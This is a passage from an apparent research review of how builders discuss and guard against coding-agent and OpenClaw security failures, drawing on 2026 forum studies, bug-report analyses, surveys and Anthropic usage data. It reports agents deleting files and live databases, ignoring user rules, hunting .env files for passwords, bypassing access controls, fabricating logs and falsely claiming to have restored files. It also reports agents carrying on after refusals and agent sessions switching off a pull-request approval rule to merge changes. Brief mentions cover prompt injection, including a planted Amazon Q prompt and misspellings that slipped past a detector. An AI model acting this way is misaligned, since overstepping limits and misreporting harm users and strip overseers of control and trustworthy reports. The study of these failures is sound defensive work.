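These studies differ in product, period and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the site. Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, which compares discussion of GitHub Copilot on Stack Overflow, Hacker News and Reddit. They collected 14,253 comments and searched them for 266 security terms. After checking the matches, they kept 383, dated June 2021 to March 2025.

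| Site | Comments collected | Matches for a security term | Comments kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 2,227 | 309 | 20 | 0.9% |
| Hacker News | 3,667 | 390 | 170 | 4.6% |
| Reddit | 8,349 | 2,659 | 193 | 2.3% |

The share on Hacker News is five times that on Stack Overflow. The comparison is reasonable because one author read every match from both sites. Reddit had too many matches to read in full, so the team first narrowed them to comments containing one of six words, such as "leak" or "privacy", that had worked well on the other two sites. The Reddit figure is therefore probably too low. If 44% of Reddit's matches had been relevant, as on Hacker News, its share would be about 14% and it would easily rank first.

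The study's definition of security is broad enough to include disputes over software licences and worries that programmers will trust Copilot too much, neither of which has much to do with controlling an agent. For much of the period, Copilot mainly suggested code. Prompt injection came up less often than the planting of bad code in Copilot's training data.

The gap between Hacker News and Stack Overflow remains when arguments about licences are set aside, at least on a rough check using the paper's breakdown by site. Hacker News supplied 54% of the comments about insecure code suggestions, and Stack Overflow supplied 7%. After adjustment for the number of comments collected from each site, insecure code came up nearly five times as often on Hacker News as on Stack Overflow, and worries about the exposure or corruption of training data came up about twice as often.

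### Why two Reddit counts are not rates of concern

Akhond and colleagues kept 446 of 1.1 million Reddit posts (0.04%) in their study of AI code editors, and 162 of about 25,000 (0.65%) in their later OpenClaw study. The second share is about 16 times the first, but this does not show that concern was 16 times as high among OpenClaw users, or that it rose 16-fold as agents became more powerful.

Much of the difference probably comes from the denominators. The larger collection goes back to January 2023 and includes general communities such as r/programming and r/ChatGPT, where many posts have nothing to do with coding agents. The OpenClaw posts come from 13 communities about or closely related to that product, between January and July 2026. Adding many unrelated posts to the OpenClaw collection would greatly lower its share, even if nobody's opinion changed.

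The study of code editors kept a post only if it reported, questioned or warned about an identifiable security or privacy issue, so a description of a sandbox that worked well would probably not qualify. Both studies also counted only the posts that open a thread. They left out replies, which in the first study included about three comments with usable advice for every post. The audits of the filters found no missed posts, but they were too small to rule out that many are missing. Each percentage therefore measures only how much one search found in one set of posts. To estimate how common concern is, researchers would need a random sample of what agent users write, including replies.

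Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a much higher figure for the same product in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They searched Reddit for OpenClaw and its earlier names, and found 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026. They kept first-person accounts of using the agent, and had an OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, label what mattered to the writer in each one and whether the writer got it. Of the 44,767 accounts that also mentioned a consequence, 2,425 (5.4%) concerned what the agent could access. That share is about eight times the one in the OpenClaw study by Akhond and colleagues.

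Ma and colleagues could count a user who was pleased that the agent had stayed within its limits, whereas the security study kept only concerns. They also included comments and left out people who had never tried the agent. Their labels are less certain because they checked the model's labeling on the same 400 posts they had used to develop the categories. Still, 5.4% is probably closer to what most people would mean by the share of users' talk that is about access.

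### Neglect, or the wrong place to look?

A low share could mean that builders neglect safety and aren't asking questions that other programmers have asked for years. Someone who has never thought of giving an agent less access won't ask how to do it. Neither Stack Overflow's rules nor a lack of readers seems to have kept security questions off the site. Asgari and colleagues compare their data with earlier research, in which security questions there averaged 2,461 views, slightly more than the 2,240 for questions about agents. About half of the security questions had an accepted answer, compared with 17% of those about agents.

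The other explanation is that people mostly use these sites when something has stopped working. A missing package halts the work and produces an error message the developer can paste into a question. An agent with too much access runs well, often better than a restricted one, until it does damage. The topics fit this explanation. Installation is the largest topic on Stack Overflow and gets accepted answers fastest, after a median of 11.7 hours, and bugs make up 49.1% of the hand-checked Visual Studio Code issues. Even security worries tend to appear on Stack Overflow as practical questions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues give the example "Why did Copilot suggest this GitHub token in a Django config?", where the token is an access key and Django is a tool for building websites.

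Precautions that work may also go unmentioned. In Ma and colleagues' data, writers got what mattered to them in 67.7% of posts about how well the agent did its task, but in only 10.7% of posts about exposure to risk. People seem to bring up risk mainly when something has gone wrong.

The differences between platforms favour this second explanation, at least for Stack Overflow and GitHub issues. If the 0.9% on Stack Overflow reflected general indifference among developers, the share on Hacker News should be about as low, but it is five times as high for the same product. Part of the gap may come from differences in who uses each site, since Hacker News probably attracts more people who enjoy arguing about the dangers of new technology. A study that followed the same developers across several sites could separate the two effects, but none of these studies did.

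Nearly every user of AI knows that models make things up, yet hallucination accounts for only 2.4% of the hand-checked Visual Studio Code issues. Rumriankit and colleagues note that surveys give such risks far more prominence, and warn against treating surveys and issue trackers as interchangeable. Similarly, 60% of respondents to Stack Overflow's own April 2026 survey said they block agents from making unapproved system changes. Some may exaggerate, but the figure would be surprising if the lack of questions meant a lack of interest.

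A low share of safety posts on a troubleshooting site is only weak evidence that builders are careless, though none of this is evidence that they are careful. The shortage of such posts may itself do harm, because a beginner who searches Stack Overflow for help with an agent will find hundreds of posts on how to get it running and very few on how to restrict it.

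## What goes wrong, and what do builders advise each other to do?

Most builders who report security trouble with coding tools describe an agent that did damage without an attacker involved. These agents deleted files, changed code that the user had put off limits, or searched for passwords. Other builders' advice is mostly sensible, but much of it helps only after the damage is done or only while someone is watching the agent.

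### Deleted files and ignored rules

In a study of AI code editors and coding agents, Akhond and colleagues sorted 446 Reddit posts by the problem each described. Security came up in 297 posts and privacy in 194, and 45 posts raised both.

Security posts fall into overlapping groups, the largest of which (43.1%) is about the tool reading, changing or deleting files without permission. Destructive actions alone account for 28.3%, or about 84 posts. Effects beyond the project's own files, such as damage to a live database or the operating system, account for 23.9%. Unsafe code makes up 18.2%, ignored user rules 16.5%, and plug-ins and MCP servers 4.7%.

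One poster reported that the agent from Replit, a service for building and hosting software, had deleted the live database behind an online product. Another had told Cursor never to push code to GitHub (upload it to the project's shared copy), but Cursor occasionally did so anyway. A rule that usually works may be worse than one that fails immediately, because the user learns to rely on it. A post about privacy described Cursor searching for .env files that might contain a database password it needed to finish its task.

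Few posts describe attacks. Prompt injection accounts for 2.7% of the security posts, or about eight. One is the post about Amazon Q, in which a planted prompt told the agent to delete users' files and wipe their cloud accounts. Forum posts probably understate how common attacks are, because a stolen access key is harder to notice than a deleted folder. The victim may find out months later, if at all, and may never connect the theft with the agent.

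None of these reports is a confirmed fault, and most rest on the poster's word. One user wrote that Windows desktop icons began to shift around while a project was open in Cursor. The study lists this under changes to the operating system, but the quoted passage shows only that the two happened at the same time.

Some posts raise concerns without describing an event. About 46 of the security posts (15.5%) have the label "general security concerns", which also covers questions about whether someone could manipulate an agent. A lack of transparency is the concern in 45.9% of the privacy posts, such as doubts about whether a vendor stores a company's code.

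Akhond and colleagues trace seven of their ten problem categories to the software around the model, two to the model itself, and one to both. For example, a model may propose opening a forbidden file, but the editor is what opens it, and the editor could refuse. This is a good argument for built-in controls. The seven-to-two split is less convincing, because Reddit posts rarely contain enough detail to establish a cause, and counting categories gives a rare problem the same weight as a common one.

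### Similar failures on GitHub

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a separate study, found a similar pattern in bug reports. It started with 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 repositories, including Claude Code's. Three language models cut these to 789 by majority vote. Three people then read those and kept 547 that convincingly described a safety failure, but they did not rerun the failures to confirm them. The study covers only harm during ordinary use, not attacks.

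Of the 547 incidents, 221 (40%) involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction, 134 (24%) a destructive operation, 100 (18%) bypassing access controls, and 44 (8%) leaking secrets. The 24% for destructive operations is close to the 28.3% on Reddit. Two teams reached these similar figures using different sites and codebooks, which makes it more believable that deletion is one of builders' main complaints.

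The shares for broken rules are much further apart, at 40% and 16.5%. Different labelling habits may explain much of the gap. Al Hasan and Biswas assigned at least 1.8 labels per incident on average, compared with about 1.1 for the Reddit security posts, so an agent that deleted a folder against orders was more likely to count under both headings in their study. People who file bug reports may also quote their instructions more often, because doing so helps prove that the software misbehaved.

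Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the incidents (60%) as high or critical in severity. In one, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, destroying 23 days of work. Someone who has lost that much is far more likely to file a report than someone who caught a mistake in time, so the 60% is not a reliable measure of how severe failures typically are.

The study also suggests that reading an agent's messages is an unreliable way to supervise it. In 86 incidents the agent reported work without evidence that it had done it, and in 53 it made up evidence, such as a fake log. One developer told an agent to add new code without changing what was already there. The agent changed a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely reported that it had restored the file.

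### Too much access in OpenClaw

Akhond and colleagues studied the personal assistant OpenClaw using 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. The results look quite different from those for coding tools, but the study also used a different codebook, which may explain some of the difference.

The coding-tool study built its categories from the posts and usually recorded the main thing the tool did, such as deleting files. The OpenClaw study used the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws whose labels describe the weakness that makes harm possible. If an agent deleted a folder because it had access to the whole disk, the coding-tool study would record a destructive action, while the OpenClaw study would probably record poor access control. The catalogue has no obvious place for an agent deleting the wrong file in a folder it rightly has access to, so the OpenClaw study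 may understate plain errors.

The percentages also count different things. The coding-tool percentages are shares of posts, while the OpenClaw percentages are shares of 521 labels, with one label for each separate weakness a report describes. One Reddit post, for example, mentions an exposed control interface, a disabled sandbox, passwords in plain text and missing logs. Reddit posts average two labels each and GitHub issues barely more than one, so Reddit accounts for 63% of the labels but 47% of the reports.

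Access weaknesses make up 35.3% of the labels, exposure of sensitive data 18.4%, injection 16.7%, and unsafe execution, which includes malicious skills, 11.7%. One user connected the agent to the chat services Discord and Telegram, then found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. While another user slept, the agent got stuck retrying a failed step and in six hours used about two million tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for.

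The injection figure includes ordinary programming flaws in which software fails to check its input, so it isn't comparable with the 2.7% for prompt injection in coding tools. In both studies, agents could reach or do more than their users meant to allow. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated teams, because the studies share two authors and much of their design.

### What builders recommend for coding tools

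Akhond and colleagues also sorted the 1,318 comments with usable advice about coding tools. These were the most common suggestions, along with logging, which was rare:

| Advice | Comments | Share of the 1,318 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Secure configuration | 345 | 26% |
| Manual review of code | 239 | 18% |
| Version control | 232 | 18% |
| Protecting sensitive files | 143 | 11% |
| Sandboxing | 105 | 8% |
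| Running a local model | 94 | 7% |
| Logging | 20 | 1.5% |

The paper gives percentages only for broader groups of advice. It describes them as shares of the comments, but they are shares of about 1,509 labels, and a comment can have several labels if it contains several suggestions. For example, the configuration group has 501 labels, which is the 33% reported in the paper but could be up to 38% of the comments.

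"Secure configuration" covers advice of very different strength. It includes settings in the coding tool that restrict what the agent may do, which work only if the tool enforces them. It also includes a suggestion to run Claude under a separate user account without access to sensitive files. The operating system enforces that restriction, so it depends much less on the model's behaviour. The 26% figure doesn't show how many comments recommend each.

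The 8% figure may understate sandboxing's popularity, because a third of the 446 posts are only about privacy, and a sandbox does little to address concerns about a vendor training on users' code. If those posts drew a third of the advice and none of it mentioned sandboxes, sandboxing would appear in about 12% of the advice on the remaining posts. Manual review and version control would each still be more common there if their mentions were spread evenly across all the posts.

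Akhond and colleagues conclude that developers frequently relied on safeguards such as sandboxing and manual review. But the 105 comments that recommend a sandbox are only advice, and their writers may not use one themselves.

The counts don't measure quality either. A suggestion that readers voted down counts as much as one they all endorsed, and a tip that ten people repeat in one thread counts ten times. The codebook also covers only measures against harm. A reply that recommends switching off permission prompts to save time would have no category, so the table can't show how much bad advice circulates.

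### How the advice to OpenClaw users differs

In the OpenClaw study, Akhond and colleagues found usable advice in 315 of 1,787 comments and divided it into 543 suggestions. Their criteria were stricter than those of the coding-tool study: they counted only concrete recommendations and excluded product tips that didn't involve a security mechanism. The coding-tool study has separate categories for reading the documentation and consulting the vendor, which together make up 9% of its labels.

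The headings for OpenClaw and coding tools don't match exactly. Least privilege for OpenClaw overlaps with secure configuration for coding tools, which also covers other settings. Monitoring for OpenClaw includes defences that act while the agent is running, whereas the closest heading for coding tools covers only logging and tracking. To make the two comparable, the table gives shares of all labels or suggestions, so the figures for coding tools are lower than in the previous table.

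| Advice | Coding tools (1,509 labels) | OpenClaw (543 suggestions) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure configuration / least privilege | 23% | 27% |
| Sandboxing / isolation | 7% | 17% |
| Logging / monitoring and runtime defence | 1% | 14% |
| Checking extensions / trust in skills and plug-ins | 2% | 12% |
| Protecting sensitive files / managing secrets | 9% | 10% |
| Manual review / human approval | 16% | 10% |
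| Restricting network access | No category | 10% |
| Version control | 15% | No category |

Several differences fit how people use the products. OpenClaw often works while its owner is away, which makes monitoring more useful. It can also run as a service that accepts connections over the internet, and one Reddit user warned of more than 900 exposed installations leaking keys and chats. Version control is less helpful for an assistant that handles messages, because nobody can roll back a message that a colleague has already read.

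The gap in isolation is harder to interpret. The OpenClaw heading includes running things only on one's own machine, which overlaps with the coding-tool heading for local models. Adding local models to sandboxing raises the coding-tool share from 7% to 13% and removes most of the gap. The OpenClaw posts are also newer on average, so opinion may have shifted toward isolation in general, and these figures can't separate that shift from the effect of the different product.

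The largest difference, in logging and monitoring, is probably real even though the headings differ, because differing definitions are unlikely to account for a tenfold gap. It also makes sense that a programmer who sees every change on the screen feels less need for a log.

Some of this advice has been built into the product. The study describes a GitHub issue in which users had trouble seeing what OpenClaw was about to do. The fix added a screen that lists pending actions and requires explicit approval. Another fix improved logging after a report that prompt injection was hard to trace. These changes also help people who never read the forum.

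### Problems with few solutions

Some problems get plenty of discussion but little advice that a builder can act on. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for both problems and solutions in about 2.2 million discussions of AI projects, collected from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. They counted 312,868 discussions as security-related, most of them identified by a classifier, and coded a sample of 753 by hand.

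| Where the problem or solution lies | Problem labels | Solution labels | Solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and systems | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

External tools do best because many of their problems are simple to fix. A developer can upgrade, remove or replace a software package with a known flaw, but usually has no such fix for a model that follows instructions planted in a document. Nguyen and colleagues found suggestions such as clearer markers between the user's text and the system's instructions, and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. In one discussion, developers reported that misspelled words were enough to get an attack past a prompt injection detector.

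The ratios exaggerate the shortage somewhat, because a problem in one part of the system can be solved in another. In one case an attacker could deceive a model with a manipulated image, and the proposed fix was ordinary software that checks the input more carefully, so the table counts the problem under models and the solution under software. A builder who can't stop a model from following instructions in a malicious email can also deny it access to the files the attacker wants. The advice on OpenClaw is mostly of this kind, and none of its seven headings is about making the model resist manipulation.

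The study is also broader than the others, covering AI projects in general rather than agents, and older, as the team selected the projects in January 2025. The most common problem it found, with 325 labels, was incompatible software, which includes crashes that many people wouldn't call a security matter. The shortage of solutions for models and data may have eased since January 2025. Still, the kinds of remedy Nguyen and colleagues found for prompt injection reduce the risk without removing it, so a builder would be unwise to rely on them alone.

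### Advice that prevents harm

In a rough sorting of the 1,509 labels for coding tools, about 52% are for measures meant to prevent harm, such as configuration, sandboxes and protection of sensitive files. Another 15% are for version control, which allows recovery, and 19% are for review, logging and monitoring of extensions, which require continuing human attention. The remaining 14% are for advice to consult company rules, documentation or the vendor.

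The preventive advice is weaker than it looks because much of it consists of settings inside the tool. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 cases from public bug reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI. One developer gave Gemini CLI 14 rules against dangerous commands, including a ban on deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in a project's version history. The tool listed all 14 as active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault.

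Only three of the 30 cases happened because a control failed outright. In 17, the control worked as designed, but the user couldn't see what it covered. For example, a Claude Code user put safety rules in a project's subfolders, where they loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files through shell commands instead, so it never received the rules. In another five cases, the user relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it.

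Yan chose cases with detailed records and coded them alone, so the 17 to 3 split doesn't estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. The cases do show that the advice to configure a tool securely is incomplete, because a builder also needs to test the setting, for instance by telling the agent to delete a worthless file that the rules protect. Even if the rule blocks that command, it may not block every other way of reaching the file.

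The advice on sensitive files has a similar weakness. Commenters recommend keeping passwords in .env files and listing those files in .gitignore, which tells version control what to leave out. This keeps the passwords out of the shared code, but it doesn't by itself stop a program on the same computer from reading them. As the Cursor post shows, an agent that needs a password may look in .env files first. Commenters who suggest separate passwords for development and the live system give better advice, because an agent with only the development password can wreck the test database but can't use that password to reach customers' data.

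The most reliable suggestions set limits outside the agent's own software. A virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, can keep the agent away from the owner's files. One commenter on OpenClaw recommended giving the agent its own GitHub access key that only lets it propose changes. With such a key, Cursor could not have altered the main copy by itself, even if it ignored the instruction not to push. Spending limits work the same way and would have ended the overnight loop early.

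These measures take more effort, which may be why people recommend them less. In the AI projects that Nguyen and colleagues studied, developers discussed sandboxing but, because of its complexity, seldom adopted it. Running a local model also takes effort. It keeps code from going to an outside provider, but an agent with access to the whole disk can delete just as much with a local model as with a hosted one.

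### Advice that only allows recovery

The most common complaint is lost code. Version control is good advice for this problem, and most programmers already know how to use it. It restores the files it tracks unless the agent has also damaged the history, but it can't undo a leak.

Yan's cases show several ways recovery can fail. One user asked Gemini CLI to show a list of old notes before deleting them, and it deleted thousands of current ones that had no backup. In the subfolder rules case, the agent corrupted a file, and the damage went into version control and the backups before anyone noticed, so restoring from backup brought the corruption back. Another user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unwanted edits. The agent stopped, then tried to undo its work with a version control command that can also discard a person's unsaved changes.

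Commenters who write "use Git", the most widely used version control system, leave out two conditions. At least one copy must be somewhere the agent can't change it, and saved versions must go back to before any damage that nobody has noticed yet. The developer whose branch Gemini CLI deleted recovered it from a remote copy.

Recovery also usually takes a lot of work. Of the 19 cases in which Yan could judge the effort, only one needed little, partly because people tend not to write long bug reports about easy recoveries. Many people also take the advice to use version control too late. Commenters on Reddit often recommend backups to someone who has just lost files.

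### Advice that asks a person to keep watching

Manual review is the second most common suggestion for coding tools. It can help with unsafe code, the subject of 18.2% of security posts, because people can read the code before using it. But it is a poor safeguard against deletion, because the command has already run by the time anyone reviews the result.

Requiring approval before each action gives people a chance to prevent harm, but only if they understand the request. In Yan's 30 cases, nobody noticed the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. The selection rules nearly guarantee this result, so it is weak evidence against human oversight. Yan included only cases in which the agent's action, or a change in how the user controlled it, had real consequences.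 A case in which a developer read a permission prompt, saw the danger and refused would rarely have qualified.

The cases are more useful for understanding what happens when people do step in. People who intervened contained the problem fully in six cases, partly in eight, and not at all in eight. The selection favours failures here too, but the reasons interventions fall short probably apply more widely. Stopping an agent prevents its next step but doesn't undo the last one. The user may not know which actions finished, and trying again can repeat one that did. Commenters who recommend watching the agent closely seldom say what to do after stopping it.

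Users also seem to dislike supervising agents. In Ma and colleagues' study of OpenClaw, users who wrote about supervising the agent mostly didn't get what mattered to them, across all six groups of values in the study, from affordability to reliability. People may write about supervision more often when it has gone badly. But users are likely to gradually stop following advice that adds to an unwelcome task, especially if the agent has behaved well for weeks.

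Logging takes less human effort, since the software can record events unattended. It rarely prevents the first mistake, but it gives the user a better record of what the agent did than the agent's own account. Given the false reports that Al Hasan and Biswas found, 1.5% of comments seems too few for a measure this easy. The software that runs the commands has to write the log and keep it where the agent can't edit it.

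Some of the people in Yan's cases changed their habits afterwards, generally by relying less on the agent to follow a rule. One added a small program that checks every file change before a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts) makes it. Another moved the safety rules to a place where the agent would always load them. Most of the bug reports end there, so it isn't known whether these people kept up their precautions.

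## Which precautions do builders take, and which do they skip?

Most people who use coding agents say they require approval before risky actions, and about half say they limit what the agent can reach. Few keep a log of what it did. Usage records suggest that the approval is often a formality, since users accept nearly every request and many turn off some or all of the requests.

### What users of coding agents report

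Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive $6. The team received 583 submissions and kept 203.

The researchers first removed 122 submissions, mostly because they were incomplete, duplicated or failed an attention check. Completion times in the social media group then fell into two clusters, so they set a 13-minute cut-off between the clusters and dropped 251 faster responses. A manual check removed seven more. Screening was sensible because paid surveys attract bots and people who click at random, but it may have left a sample more careful than average, since someone who rushes through a survey may also rush through permission prompts. The main results were in the same direction in the Prolific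 group, where the cut-off removed nobody.

| Precaution | Share of the 203 respondents |
|---|---|
| Requiring approval or warnings before risky actions | 63% |
| Restricting the agent's access | 53% |
| Extra human review of high-risk changes | 50% |
| Logging or auditing the agent's actions | 20% |

The 63% is close to the 60% of respondents to Stack Overflow's April survey who said they block unapproved system changes. Neither figure measures how many people chose this precaution deliberately. Claude Code, which 79% of Wu and colleagues' respondents used, had long asked for approval by default, so a developer could truthfully report this precaution without opening the settings. The 53% is also hard to interpret, because "restricting access" could mean a separate user account or one line in an instruction file.

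### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues also asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 203 respondents, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share for any single type was lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The 64% therefore includes developers who approve web searches with little scrutiny but read every delete command, which may be reasonable.

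One might expect people who review code carefully to read permission prompts carefully too. Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved some type of action without close review. Among the 97 others, 65 (67%) did. Wu and colleagues compare the two groups with an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference:

odds ratio = (64 / 41) / (65 / 32) = 1.56 / 2.03 = 0.77

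The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42. If the true share of hasty approvers among the other developers is 67%, the share among careful reviewers could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The survey is too small to rule out a real link between the two habits. The more useful result is that 61% of the careful code reviewers in the survey also approve actions hastily.

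Developers who inspected diffs, which show line-by-line changes to a file, read some approval prompts more closely. They were less likely to quickly approve four types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Only six of the 76 combinations of review habit and action type that the team tested passed its statistical threshold, so this is a lead for further research.

People who gave their agents more autonomy did not seem to compensate by using more safeguards. Greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, but with the use of safeguards in none of 110. If many developers had stopped reading approval prompts because they had built a good sandbox, which would be sensible, greater autonomy should have been associated with more safeguards.

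### Awareness of incidents

Seventy-three percent of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who reported no incidents or concerns (odds ratio 3.02, interval 1.46 to 6.38).

Hearing about incidents may not be what makes people careless, since someone who works with agents all day hears more stories and also faces more prompts. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they joined the survey, the odds ratio fell only to 2.76. But "daily" use covers both a developer who sees ten prompts a day and one who sees three hundred, so the adjustment can't remove the whole effect of heavy use.

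The cause could also run the other way. A developer who approves commands without reading them gives the agent more chances to do something alarming, and may learn about the risks as a result. One of the survey's examples of worrying practices is passwords written directly into generated code, which a developer could easily find in their own project. The survey collected all the answers at once, so it can't show which came first.

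Still, the result gives little reason to hope that publicising incidents will make people read their prompts. Worry didn't help much either. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands. Those who were more concerned were somewhat more likely to remove sensitive details before prompting the agent, but no more likely to use safeguards.

### How people read a permission prompt

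In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked more directly what people do when a permission request appears. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design a survey. It had 115 respondents, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The team recruited through its own contacts, Reddit and other social media, so people with strong feelings about permissions may be overrepresented.

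About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least a fifth of respondents said they pay close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. They may mean that they choose their settings with care, but the gap also shows how much self-reported figures depend on the wording of the question.

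Most people said they adjust their care to the risk. About 77% check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Sixty-two percent would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant root access, which gives full control of a machine.

These limits work only if the agent asks for permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads are on Claude Code's built-in list of actions that need no further check. Unless a user has set a rule that blocks a password file, the agent may therefore read it without asking, even if the user would have refused.

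Refusing an agent's request can also restrict it less than the user expects. One interviewee was fixing a bug with OpenAI's Codex and turned down several of its requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on. It may have found a harmless alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

### Do people watch the agent instead?

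A developer who approves everything may still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

Interviews from a year earlier give a different impression. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu talked to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. Monitoring was rare, and most participants never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers, and participants mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. People with longer tasks may monitor agents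 more, or they may pay less attention. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, includes a separate "wait" stage because some developers turn to other agents or unrelated activities while one is running.

Developers discussed reviewing the agent's results more than any other form of oversight, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts developers use when they do it. They treat the agent's plan as a true account of what it did, take passing tests as proof that the code is right, and skim summaries for anything odd. They also tend to trust the agent when the work involves a language or tool they don't know. One participant delivered a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The researchers see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the large volume of output, which seems fair. But all four concern the finished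 work, so they can miss harmful commands. Al Hasan and Biswas also describe cases of false reports, which are another reason not to rely on the plan or the summary.

Vendors can observe some of these precautions directly. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops), compared with about 5% among users with around ten sessions.

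Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of attention to safety. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). None of the main reasons Anthropic lists involves a dangerous action. Wu and colleagues likewise found that 65% of respondents stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. People who stop approving each step also lose the chance to refuse at a prompt, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals.

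### What usage records show about prompts

The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text commands that control a computer). As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, so in practice they allow almost anything.

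These records cover only one product and don't show where the sessions ran. Bypassing a prompt in a disposable virtual machine is much less worrying than bypassing one on a laptop that holds credentials for a customer database.

The 97% approval rate is also less alarming than it sounds, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Testing whether people notice a dangerous command requires planting one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may come from selection, because people who don't read prompts reach the fiftieth sooner.

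The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also had an interest in a low score, since it published the result while promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if the real catch rate were several times the measured 13.6%, the prompt would still be a poor defence.

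Alex Wauters, a developer, made a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), which covers more than 40,000 runs, reports that players missed about a third of the threats on average, fewer than Anthropic's testers missed. The game can't measure how people behave at work, because about 34% of its commands were threats, the players knew they were being tested, and they lost time for mistakes. Still, the contrast with the testers illustrates how much people's ability to catch threats depends on expecting them.

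The game also shows why reading the command alone may not be enough. Players approved "npm run analyze" 65% of the time. The command runs whatever script a project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside address. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the script. Players also blocked a harmless command that deletes old build files 45% of the time, so being suspicious of every command can block legitimate work.

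Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, handles most approvals instead of the user. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

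The change makes adoption harder to measure, because a user who sees few prompts may have turned off a safeguard or have a newer one. Wu and colleagues ran their survey just as the change took effect, so some respondents may have been describing prompts they no longer saw.

### Approvals that may have had no human behind them

Companies often require a second person to approve a proposed code change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the main version of their software. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines how this rule worked at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup with three engineers, including Manji, the technical lead.

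From 3 October to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version, apart from those by an automatic update bot, had the required approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a Claude Code session using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji, the technical lead.

A person may still have looked at some of those 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions and had an agent pass them on, left others to agents, and kept no record of which were which. Agents also helped with some of the other 192 approvals. One of the two other engineers had agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked the findings and decided what to post. The same engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, but GitHub doesn't support conditional approvals, and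 both changes were merged without the fix.

The agents could also switch off the rule that required approval. On several occasions before October, sessions using Manji's account switched off the rule, merged changes, and switched it back on. Between 21 September and 8 October, Manji wrote down 45 standing corrections for the agents. Software fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, and the other 35 existed only as text for the agents to read.

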